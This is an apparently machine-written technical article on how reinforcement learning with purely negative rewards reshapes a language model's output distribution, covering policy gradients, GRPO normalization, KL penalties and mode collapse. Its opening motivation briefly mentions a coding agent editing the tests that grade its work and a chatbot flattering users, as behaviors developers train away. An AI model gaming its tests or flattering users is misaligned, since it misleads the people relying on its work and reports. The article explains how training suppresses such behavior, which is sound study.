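# What Language Models Converge Toward When Training Only Penalizes a Behavior

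## Background: how rewards and penalties change a language model

Developers of language models often want to remove one behavior without prescribing another. They may want a chatbot to stop flattering its users, or a coding agent to stop editing the tests that grade its work. A common method is to have the model generate replies and give each one a score, called a reward, that is negative if the reply contains the unwanted behavior. The reward is purely negative if all other replies score zero.

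A reward that only penalizes a behavior does not specify which permitted reply should replace a forbidden one. The replacement depends on the probabilities the model gave to replies before this training, the rule that turns scores into changes to the model, and the source of the scored replies. Some experiments support the common claim that penalties narrow a model's behavior to a few alternatives, and others contradict it.

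### Replies, logits and the softmax

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities the model gave to each of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible replies to a prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) calls this distribution the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves through scores on its own actions.

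The probabilities start out as logits, which are unrestricted real numbers, one per token. The softmax function exponentiates each logit $z_v$ and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

$$\pi(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

Because of the shared denominator, no probability can change alone. For example, three options with logits 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first logit drops to 1 and the others stay the same, the probabilities become about 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, so the second and third options each become about 1.7 times as likely.

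Giving each whole reply its own logit is convenient for small examples. In a real network, however, all logits depend on the same parameters, so an update that lowers the probability of one reply also shifts the logits of similar replies.

### Reward and the policy gradient

The reward $r(y)$ is a number the trainer assigns to a reply $y$. It may come from a second model that imitates human judgments. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes the reward instead, for example by comparing a final answer with the known solution or by running tests on code.

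Training aims to raise the expected reward, which is the average of $r(y)$ weighted by the policy's probabilities. To do so it moves the model's parameters $\theta$ a small step in the direction in which the expected reward grows fastest, the gradient. The obstacle is the number of replies. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ different replies of 100 tokens, and no computer can sum over them. An identity from calculus, $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, gets around this by turning the gradient into an average that a modest number of samples can estimate:

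$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \,\right]$$

This is the policy gradient, and the simplest algorithm that uses it is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The algorithm samples some replies and scores them. For each reply, it computes the direction in parameter space that would make the reply more likely and multiplies that direction by the reward. It then takes a small step along the average. A positive reward pushes the reply's probability up, a negative reward pushes it down, and a reward of zero contributes nothing to the step.

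For a sampled reply $y$, the derivative of $\log \pi(y)$ is $1 - \pi(y)$ with respect to the logit of $y$ and $-\pi(v)$ with respect to the logit of any other reply $v$. A step with a positive reward therefore raises the logit of the sampled reply and lowers all the others, and a step with a negative reward does the opposite.

### Baseline and advantage

Estimates from a few samples are noisy, so practitioners subtract a baseline $b$ from each reward, usually the average reward of several replies to the same prompt. The difference $r(y) - b$, called the advantage, replaces the raw reward in the formula. A baseline that does not depend on the sampled reply does not change the expected gradient. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves this by showing that the extra term equals $b$ times the gradient of the sum of all probabilities, which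 is zero because that sum is always one. An average that includes the reply's own reward does not quite meet this condition, but Lambert shows that this only shrinks the advantages by a constant factor.

If four sampled replies earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, and subtracting it gives advantages of +0.75 for the first reply and −0.25 for each of the others. If the trainer instead gives 0, −1, −1 and −1, the average is −0.75 and the advantages are the same. Once the algorithm subtracts an average, whether a reply gains or loses probability depends on how its reward compares with those of the other samples, not on the reward's sign, so a reply with zero reward can become more likely. Reward conventions do vary. Lambert describes verifiable rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, while *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu,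 Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses +1 and −1.

DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which builds on this comparison. It samples a group of replies to one prompt and divides each reply's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When all replies in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the rewards for that prompt do not change the model.

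### The KL penalty

A model that chases reward without restraint can end up far from ordinary language. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and excessive special characters among the symptoms. To limit the drift, trainers keep a frozen copy of the model from before this training, the reference model, and charge the policy for moving away from it. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, with a coefficient β as its weight:

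$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta \sum_{y} \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

A large β holds the policy close to the reference model, and a small β lets the reward move it further away. The sum is zero when the two distributions agree. Each term is weighted by the policy's own probability, so the sum becomes very large when the policy favors a reply that the reference model almost never gives, and infinite if the reference probability is zero. Abandoning a reply increases the sum much less. If the reference model splits evenly between two replies, dropping one completely raises the sum from zero to log 2, or about 0.69. The objective has an exact solution, which is very simple when the reward is purely negative.

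Many training runs do not follow this objective closely. According to Lambert, developers of reasoning models often removed the KL penalty as their runs grew longer and rewards became harder to exploit. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) names GLM-4.5 and Olmo as recent projects that left it out.

Those who keep the penalty have to estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examined the simplest estimate, the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for the sampled reply. Subtracting this estimate from the reward gives the correct gradient, but placing it directly in the loss, the quantity that the optimizer minimizes, gives a gradient that averages to zero. The penalty then adds noise without systematically pulling the model toward the reference model, whatever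 the value of β. In the paper's experiments, placing the estimate in the loss made training unstable for Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, at two of the β values tried. GRPO usually places a different estimate in the loss, which trained stably but also has a biased gradient. A published β is therefore weak evidence that a run was heading for the optimum of the formula above.

### On-policy and off-policy training

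REINFORCE is an on-policy method. Its gradient is an average over replies from the current policy, so each update needs new samples from the current model. Training is off-policy when the replies come from another source, such as an older copy of the model, a different model or human writers.

The boundary is blurred in practice. Large runs often take several steps on one batch of samples, or generate replies on some machines while others update the model, so the samples come from a slightly older version of the policy. Lambert also notes that work on human preferences can use "on-policy" more loosely, to include replies that the same model gave before training started.

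The best-known off-policy method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). It trains on a fixed set of reply pairs, each with one preferred and one rejected reply, and widens the gap between the two replies' log-probabilities, each measured relative to the reference model.

The effect of a penalty depends heavily on where the replies come from. On-policy training can penalize only replies the model produces, so it penalizes a reply less often as that reply becomes rarer. A reply with a probability of 0.001, for example, appears about once in a thousand samples. Off-policy training on a fixed dataset can keep penalizing a forbidden reply long after the model has almost stopped producing it.

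### Measures of diversity

Removing a reply always changes the distribution. Researchers need a measure of spread to tell whether the policy has also become narrower than the removal requires, and each of the usual measures misses some cases.

Entropy is the most common:

$$H = -\sum_y \pi(y) \log \pi(y)$$

Entropy is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when one reply has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum of log n when all n possible replies are equally likely. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on the content of the replies. If a refusal and a helpful answer swap probabilities, the entropy stays the same, so a model that has started refusing half of its prompts can look as diverse as before by this measure.

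Another problem is that experimenters usually report the average entropy of single tokens, because the entropy of whole replies is impractical to compute. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, trained small models to find paths through graphs in which each route passed through a different category of things, such as birds or fruits. Adding a reward for variety to GRPO made the models use more categories, but their token entropy did not distinguish them from models trained without that reward. The mismatch between token entropy and variety was worse on science questions. Self-distillation, in which a copy of the model with a correct solution in its prompt guides the training, produced higher token entropy than GRPO but solved fewer questions within sixteen attempts.

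That last quantity is pass@16. In general, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Experimenters estimate it by drawing n samples, at least k of them, counting the c correct ones, and computing

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

At k = 1, this measure is ordinary accuracy. At large k, a problem the model rarely solves counts almost as much as one it reliably solves. For example, an answer with a probability of 0.05 appears at least once in sixteen samples 56% of the time. Zhu and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before they trained it, solved 6.1% of the problems in the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, at k = 1 and 46.7% at k = 256.

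Pass@k measures variety only when it leads to a correct answer, so it does not apply to tasks without a checkable answer. It also counts two different proofs of the same result as one success, and it rewards guessing. Blind guessing on a question with four options reaches a pass@16 of 99%. This weakens the comparison Nicolicioiu and colleagues make on multiple-choice science questions. Guessing affects their graph task less, since a random path rarely reaches the target.

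The most direct measure is the number of distinct answers in a fixed number of samples. On the graph task, Nicolicioiu and colleagues counted the categories that appeared in 64 sampled paths. The count depends on the rule for treating two answers as the same. Exact matching counts every paraphrase as a new answer, while matching on the final result combines different lines of reasoning that reach the same result. The count also ignores frequency. A policy that gives one reply 96% of the time and four others 1% each will almost certainly produce all five in a thousand samples, as would a policy that gives all five equally often.

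### A prompt with five replies

For example, suppose a model has only five possible replies to a prompt. The logits below are the natural logarithms of the replies' probabilities, one of many sets of logits that produce the same distribution.

| Reply | Probability | Logit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | −0.69 | forbidden |
| B | 0.30 | −1.20 | permitted |
| C | 0.12 | −2.12 | permitted |
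| D | 0.05 | −3.00 | permitted |
| E (a refusal) | 0.03 | −3.51 | permitted |

These are the reference model's probabilities before any penalty. The forbidden set contains only A, and the permitted set contains the other four replies. The entropy is about 1.22 nats, compared with 1.61 for five equally likely replies, so the distribution is about as spread out as an even choice among 3.4 replies. Ten samples contain 3.4 distinct replies on average, and a hundred contain 4.9.

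The trainer now gives A a negative reward and every other reply a reward of zero. A policy that always answers B, one that always refuses, and one that spreads its answers evenly over B, C, D and E all earn the highest possible expected reward, which is zero. If the trainer gives no other signal, where does A's probability of 0.50 go?

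## What makes a reward purely negative

The reward alone does not settle where A's probability goes, and the exact definition of a purely negative reward shows why. For a forbidden set $F$ and a penalty $c > 0$, the reward is

$$r(y) = \begin{cases} -c & \text{if } y \in F \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The expected reward is then $-c\,\pi(F)$, where $\pi(F)$ is the total probability of the forbidden replies. Every policy with $\pi(F) = 0$ reaches the maximum, however it divides its probability among the permitted replies.

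The important part of the definition is that the reward is flat over the permitted set, meaning that every permitted reply gets the same score. Suppose a trainer gives −3 to forbidden replies, −1 to long-winded ones and 0 to concise ones. No reply earns a positive score, but the reward is not purely negative, because it favors concise replies over other permitted ones. A reward of 0 for forbidden replies and +1 for all others uses no negative numbers, but it sets the model the same problem as a purely negative reward.

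### Why the minus sign does not matter

If the trainer adds a constant $k$ to the reward of every reply, the expected reward of every policy rises by $k$, so the best policy stays the same. This is also true with a KL penalty, because the penalty does not depend on the reward.

The expected gradient also stays the same, because adding $k$ amounts to subtracting a baseline of $-k$. The extra term is

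$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[k\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\right] = k \sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) = k \sum_y \nabla \pi(y) = k\,\nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = k\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

*Beyond Imitation* (2025) applies the same identity token by token to show that a reward and a reshaped version of it have the same policy gradient. The proof above sums over complete replies of every length, and the trainer scores each reply once, so length doesn't matter. A constant added to the reward at every step would total more in longer episodes and could change the optimum.

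With $c = 1$ and $k = 1$, the rewards −1 and 0 become 0 and +1. The two versions have the same optimum and the same expected gradient, but they can behave differently in practice. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) added different constants to the reward of agents that defend a simulated computer network. The agents were trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how far each batch of samples can move the policy. In a standard implementation, the policy shares a limit on update size with a second component that predicts future reward. After separating the two components and retuning the training settings, the researchers concluded that the sign of the reward was not the main factor in the agents' performance.

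### Rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones

When every answer is either right or wrong, the two probabilities sum to one:

$$P(\text{wrong}) = 1 - P(\text{right}), \qquad \nabla P(\text{wrong}) = -\nabla P(\text{right})$$

Zhu and colleagues split the usual ±1 reward into a reward for right answers and a penalty for wrong ones, then trained models on each part alone. The exact gradients of the two parts are equal, because raising the probability of right answers is the same objective as lowering the probability of wrong ones.

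Giving the parts different weights does not change this. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes many training methods by the weight $w_S$ they put on successes and the weight $w_F$ they put on failures. For a single prompt, the identity above reduces the exact gradient to $(w_S + w_F)\,\nabla P(\text{right})$, so only the sum of the weights matters. As written in *AGPO* (2026), Weighted-REINFORCE amounts to a reward of +λ for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues, who introduced the method, use a λ of 0.1, so the weights sum to 1.1, compared with 2 for the ordinary ±1 reward. The exact gradient points in the same direction but is 55% as long, as if the trainer had only lowered the learning rate.

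Yet Zhu and colleagues found clear differences between models trained only on right answers and models trained only on wrong ones, as did Tang, Zhan and colleagues later in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025). The exact gradient cannot produce these differences, so they must come from the ways real training departs from it.

Sampling is one exception. In the five-reply example, a trainer can give A a reward of −1 and the other replies 0, or give A 0 and the others +1. The table shows the change in each logit, per unit of learning rate, after a single sample and on average.

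| Reply | A sampled, reward −1 | B sampled, reward +1 | Average under either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (forbidden) | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.250 |
| B | +0.30 | +0.70 | +0.150 |
| C | +0.12 | −0.12 | +0.060 |
| D | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.025 |
| E (a refusal) | +0.03 | −0.03 | +0.015 |

The averages are the same, but the logits of C, D and E rise after a penalty on A and fall after a reward for B. A training run has a limited number of these noisy steps, and each step changes the probabilities used to draw the next samples.

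*BroRL* (Liu, Lu et al., 2025) analyzes this effect for a single update on single tokens. The update raises the logits of unsampled tokens when the probability-weighted sum of the sampled rewards is negative, and lowers them when it is positive. The effect shrinks as the sample grows, because fewer tokens with significant probability remain unsampled. For example, a token with probability 0.05 is absent from a sample of 16 about 44% of the time, but almost never from a sample of 512.

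Adding a constant to every reward can also change the average update when training reuses a batch for several updates. The proof that constants have no effect on average requires samples from the current policy, but after the first update the batch comes from an older one. If $\mu$ is the older distribution, adding $k$ to every reward adds $k(\mu(v) - \pi(v))$ to the average change in the logit of reply $v$, which pulls the policy back toward $\mu$. For example, suppose training has already lowered the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.20, but half of the batch is still A. The −1/0 rule now lowers A's logit by 0.40 on average, and the 0/+1 rule lowers it by only 0.10. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) shows that an off-policy constant shift has the same effect as adding some supervised training on the sampled replies. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an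 Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) similarly describes the effect as imitation of an older version of the model.

PPO and GRPO partly correct for old samples by multiplying each advantage by the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability at sampling time. They also clip this ratio. With the clip range of 0.2 that Zhu and colleagues used, a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by more than 20% if its advantage is positive, or fallen by more than 20% if its advantage is negative. Adding a constant can change an advantage's sign and therefore which limit applies.

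Length weighting changes the objective. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) points out that GRPO divides each reply's contribution by its length, as do several open-source versions of PPO. On fresh samples, this is equivalent to replacing the reward $r(y)$ with $r(y)/|y|$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Under the 0/+1 rule, a permitted reply of 100 tokens then earns 0.01 and one of 200 tokens earns 0.005, so the reward now favors short permitted replies. Under the −1/0 rule, all permitted replies still earn zero, but a long forbidden reply is penalized less than a short one.

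*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that GRPO favors shorter replies when it trains only on right answers and longer ones when it trains only on wrong answers. Performance followed the same trends when the researchers stopped dividing the loss by reply length, so length weighting does not explain every difference between the two kinds of training.

### How group averaging turns a penalty into a reward

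Many trainers who apply a penalty also end up rewarding permitted replies, because their algorithm subtracts the group's average reward. Suppose a model gives eight replies to a prompt and two of them are forbidden. Each forbidden reply gets a reward of −1 and each permitted reply gets 0, so the mean is −0.25. Subtracting the mean gives each forbidden reply an advantage of −0.75 and each permitted reply +0.25. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, 0.43, which gives −1.73 and +0.58.

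Each of the six permitted replies now gains probability, whether it helps the user or refuses to answer. With raw penalties, these six samples would contribute nothing to the update. Raw penalties raise the logits of unsampled replies, as in the table above. But group advantages sum to zero, so their effects on an unsampled reply's logit cancel if each reply has its own logit.

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for right-or-wrong rewards, adding any constant to the rewards does not change the GRPO update. The size of the penalty does not change it either. If the penalty is −10 instead of −1, the mean and standard deviation are both ten times as large, so the advantages are still −1.73 and +0.58. A trainer who uses GRPO with no other reward therefore cannot strengthen a prohibition by raising $c$.

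The advantages depend on how common violations are. In a group of eight replies with one violation, the advantage is −2.65 for the violation and +0.38 for each of the others. If each reply has a 0.05 probability of being a violation, about two thirds of groups of eight contain none and produce no update, but a violation that does occur gets a large negative advantage.

Zhu and colleagues argue that normalization preserves the sign of the reward when rewards are +1 and −1. They are right, because the mean of a mixed group lies between the two values. But when rewards are −1 and 0, normalization makes the zeros positive. To train on wrong answers alone, they had to switch normalization off, because otherwise a batch in which every reward is −1 would have had advantages of zero. An experiment that gives −1 for violations and leaves normalization on therefore does not test penalties alone.

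### Constraints, preference pairs, unlikelihood and graded penalties

Four other training or decoding methods also discourage behavior, but they differ from a purely negative reward in ways that affect what replaces it.

A hard constraint makes forbidden replies impossible. One example is beam blocking, which stops a text generator from repeating any short sequence of words. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* that blocking also removes repetitions that occur naturally in human writing. Blocking acts when the model generates text and leaves its parameters unchanged. A penalty changes the parameters, but it only reduces the reward for violations. If the trainer also gives +5 for completing a task, and the model can complete it only by breaking the rule, a penalty of −1 will not prevent the violation.

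A preference pair discourages one reply and provides another to replace it. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the DPO gradient into a part that raises the log-probability of the preferred reply and a part that lowers that of the rejected one. If both replies are permitted, the pair still ranks them, whereas a purely negative reward treats them as equal.

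Welleck and colleagues introduced unlikelihood training to reduce repetition. When their baseline model always picked the most likely next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its output were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. The method lowers the probability of listed tokens by adding a loss of $-\log(1-p)$ for each one, where $p$ is the token's probability. It also keeps the ordinary loss, which raises the probability of the actual next token in the training text, so the text supplies a replacement for the penalized token.

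This ordinary loss can outweigh the redistribution from the penalty. With equal weights and one listed token, the combined update raises the logits of all other tokens only if the listed token's probability is above 0.5. Below that, it lowers every logit except the actual next word's. A variant penalizes repeated phrases in the model's own continuations, so it is closer to an on-policy penalty. However, Welleck and colleagues mixed these updates with training on human text.

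A cruder method minimizes $\log p$ for the unwanted text. Wang and colleagues note that this loss has no lower bound and specifies no target. A purely negative reward also lacks a target, but its expected value cannot rise above zero, and its gradient shrinks as violations become rare. If a reply has its own logit and a probability of 0.001, a penalty of 1 lowers that logit by about 0.001 per unit of learning rate, in expectation. An unlikelihood loss also lowers it by 0.001, while minimizing $\log p$ lowers it by 0.999.

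A graded penalty comes from a classifier that estimates, for example, how toxic a reply is. If the reward is minus the classifier's score, two harmless replies with scores of 0.01 and 0.03 get different rewards. The reward therefore ranks the permitted replies and is highest for whatever text the classifier scores lowest. GRPO magnifies such small differences because it divides each reward's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. If four replies score 0.01 and four score 0.03, their advantages are +1 and −1, as large as if half of the group had broken the rule outright.

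The division can also change the direction of the expected update when rewards take more than two values, as *GradAlign* (2026) shows with an example of three equally likely actions. When the actions are compared in pairs, the normalization preserves which reward is larger but not the size of the difference. A trainer can restore flatness by giving the same reward to every reply below a chosen threshold.

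### The size of the permitted set

Two rewards can both fit the definition and still leave the model very different amounts of freedom. Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24 and the trainer penalizes wrong answers. If the model replies with only a three-digit number, the penalty forbids 899 of the 900 possible replies and determines the behavior completely, since only 408 is left. If the model also writes out its reasoning, every text that ends in 408 is permitted and receives the same reward, even if some of its steps are faulty.

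The rule "Do not use this word" is at the other extreme. If the word is one token in a vocabulary of 50,000, about 99.8% of all possible 100-token strings do not contain it. Most of these strings are gibberish, but the sensible ones are too many to list, and they include essays, jokes, refusals and replies in other languages.

The number of permitted replies is separate from the probability that the model gives one. A model may already answer 408 in 95% of its samples, and use the forbidden word in 60% of its essays. The probability determines how often violations occur during on-policy training, and the number determines how many different replies the model can still give once violations have stopped.

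The number of replies a prohibition still allows also affects how to interpret a loss of diversity. If 408 is the only answer allowed, a model that always gives it has lost all its entropy, but this is not diversity collapse. A model has collapsed if it responds to a banned word by writing the same essay every time, because many other essays would also avoid the word.

Much of the evidence on penalties comes from tasks that permit only a small set of outputs. Zhu and colleagues, for example, trained on 7,500 mathematics problems with checkable final answers. The simulation in *BroRL* is an intermediate case, with 10,000 correct tokens in a vocabulary of 128,000.

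Results from training on math problems may not carry over to banning a word, because a penalty keeps changing the model for longer when few replies are permitted. In math, the probability taken from one wrong answer often goes to another, which the trainer then penalizes, and this can continue until the right answer has nearly all the probability. With a banned word, the penalties end as soon as the model stops using it, whatever it writes instead.

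## The exact optimum: the reference model with the forbidden part removed

A KL penalty determines where A's probability goes. With a flat reward alone, all policies without violations are equally good, but for any β above zero, exactly one policy maximizes the objective. This policy, the target distribution, is the reference model with the probabilities of forbidden replies scaled down and those of all permitted replies scaled up by one common factor.

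### Deriving the target

The objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Since $r(y) = \beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, both parts fit into one sum:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The last sum would be a KL divergence if its denominators added up to one. Dividing them by their total, $Z$, turns them into a distribution:

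$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives the proof in this form, using rewards of 1 and 0, which have the same target as rewards of 0 and −1.

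For a purely negative reward, let $f$ be the probability that the reference model gives to the whole forbidden set. Then $Z = 1 - f + f e^{-c/\beta}$, and

$$\pi^*(y) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,/\,Z & \text{if } y \text{ is permitted} \\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{-c/\beta}\,/\,Z & \text{if } y \text{ is forbidden} \end{cases}$$

When $c$ is much larger than β, $e^{-c/\beta}$ is close to zero and $Z$ is close to $1 - f$. The target is then the reference model conditioned on the reply breaking no rule. The table shows the five-reply example, in which $f$ is 0.50.

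| c/β | A (forbidden) | B | C | D | E (a refusal) | KL cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.120 | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.439 | 0.175 | 0.073 | 0.044 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.528 | 0.211 | 0.088 | 0.053 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.596 | 0.238 | 0.099 | 0.060 | 0.65 |
| very large | 0 | 0.600 | 0.240 | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.69 |

B is 2.5 times as likely as C in every row. The penalty and β together determine how much of A's probability remains, but they don't affect the relative probabilities of the permitted replies.

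The ratio $c/\beta$ does not have to be very large. Rearranging the formula shows what it takes to reach a violation rate of $\varepsilon$:

$$\frac{c}{\beta} = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon} + \log\frac{f}{1-f}$$

For the optimum to have one violation per thousand replies, the ratio of the penalty to β must be about 6.9 if the reference model breaks the rule half the time, and about 9.9 if it breaks the rule 95% of the time. Dymetman derives an equivalent formula and recommends choosing a violation rate and calculating β from it, because the same β produces different rates with different reference models. With a penalty of 1 and a β of 0.001, the ratio is 1,000, and violations at the optimum are too rare ever to observe.

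### What conditioning does to diversity

In the example, conditioning lowers the entropy from 1.22 to 1.05 nats, equivalent to going from 3.4 equally likely replies to 2.9. The reference model's entropy is 0.69 nats for the even split between A and the other replies, plus half of the 1.05 nats for the spread among B, C, D and E, because the model gives one of those four only half the time. Conditioning removes A, and with it the 0.69 nats. The relative probabilities of the other four don't change, so their 1.05 nats now counts in full.

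Entropy can also rise. If the reference model gave A a probability of 0.90 and the other four replies shared the remaining 0.10 in the same proportions, its entropy would be 0.43 nats, and conditioning would raise it to the same 1.05 nats. A change in entropy after a ban is therefore weak evidence about diversity collapse unless the experimenter knows how much conditioning alone would have changed the entropy.

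The KL divergence provides a better test. Dymetman proves that, for any policy that never breaks the rule,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \log\frac{1}{1-f} + \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{cond}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{cond}}$ is the conditioned reference model. The first term is the unavoidable cost of obeying the rule, −ln(1 − 0.50) = 0.69 nats in the example. Anything beyond it measures how far the policy has moved for other reasons. Always answering B costs 1.20 nats and always refusing costs 3.51. An even spread over the four permitted replies costs 1.07, although it is more diverse than the conditioned model. The KL penalty favors the reference model's own preferences, whether these are broad or narrow.

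A model can keep those preferences and still behave very differently. Suppose that, for one prompt, the reference model breaks the rule 95% of the time, refuses 3% of the time and gives a useful permitted answer 2% of the time. Conditioning keeps the 3 to 2 ratio of refusals to useful answers, so the conditioned model refuses 60% of the time, even though training never rewarded refusals. Conditioning happens separately for each prompt, so the same model may barely change on prompts where violations were rare.

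### The target as a Bayesian update

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the target through Bayes' rule, which updates a prior belief using evidence. The prior is the reference model's distribution over replies, and the evidence is that the reply is acceptable. The factor $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ serves as the probability that reply $y$ is acceptable. It can do so because the reward is zero or less, which keeps the factor between 0 and 1. Multiplying the prior by this factor and rescaling gives the posterior, which is the target distribution.

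For a purely negative reward, sampling from the optimum is equivalent to sampling from the reference model and having an inspector pass every permitted reply and each forbidden one with probability $e^{-c/\beta}$. If $c/\beta$ is 2, the inspector passes 13.5% of forbidden replies. Out of 1,000 replies from the reference model in the example, all 500 permitted ones and about 68 of the 500 forbidden ones pass, so A makes up 12% of what remains, as in the table. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly says that the update is modest when the KL penalty is strong and comes close to treating the reward as absolute truth when it is weak. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) briefly proves the same equivalence for whole sequences of states an agent visits.

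If the inspector never misses a violation, anyone can sample from the target without training by generating replies from the reference model until one follows the rule. Korbak and colleagues list this kind of filtering as the simplest alternative to training. In the example it takes two attempts on average, and the KL divergence of 0.69 nats is the natural logarithm of two.

Korbak and colleagues also describe a dialogue system that must never curse but may otherwise behave normally. Their target sets the probability of every text containing a curse to zero and multiplies the probabilities of all other texts by the same factor, which they say avoids degeneration. They distinguish two ways that training toward such a target can fail: the trainer may specify the wrong target, or the trained model may approximate the right one badly. Researchers who agree on the formula for the optimum disagree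 about which of these failures explains the diversity losses they see in practice.

### The argument that the objective is designed to collapse

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that mode collapse comes from the target distribution, $\pi^*$. Maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing the policy's KL divergence from $\pi^*$. If $\pi^*$ is concentrated on a few replies, a perfectly executed training run therefore ends with a concentrated policy, however much data and computing power the trainer has.

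To find out whether it is concentrated, they compare the probabilities of two replies under the target. $Z$ cancels, which leaves

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

If the two rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the ratio is the same as in the reference model for any β. A correct answer that the reference model rarely gives therefore stays just as rare relative to a common correct answer, even if the KL penalty is loosened. If the rewards differ, the gap grows exponentially as β shrinks. Suppose the reference model assigns equal probability to two replies whose rewards are 0.1 apart. With a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the better reply becomes $e^{100}$ times as likely as the other, which is more than $10^{43}$ times.

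Trainers usually either reward all correct answers equally or use varied rewards with a small β. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the target often has most of its probability in one region. The conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), adds that this holds regardless of the optimization algorithm.

The mathematics is correct, but whether the result counts as "collapse" depends on the standard of comparison. GX-Chen and colleagues call a target multimodal if all high-reward replies have a high probability. The conditioned model in the five-reply example fails this test, because B has a probability of 0.60 and the refusal only 0.06. But the reference model already preferred B to the refusal by ten to one. With a purely negative reward, only the equal-reward half of the argument applies to the permitted replies.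 It shows that training will not correct the reference model's existing preferences among those replies, but it does not show that the target has lost any variety among them.

For most prohibitions, giving every permitted reply equal probability would also be the wrong goal. If the rule bans one word, nearly all permitted strings are gibberish, and only the reference model's probabilities keep them rare. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called MARA, which raises the rewards of good but unlikely replies. It suits tasks where a trainer can tell good replies from merely permitted ones.

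In one such task, they trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. At several values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number, most often 1, which the model had preferred from the start. The target explains less of this than the paper's title suggests. Because the two numbers earn the same reward, the target keeps the reference model's ratio between them in every run. A run that settled on 2 therefore cannot have reached the target, and a run that settled on 1 matches it only if the model almost never chose 2 before training. Some of the collapse onto one number must come from how the runs approached the target.

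### Graded penalties and small β

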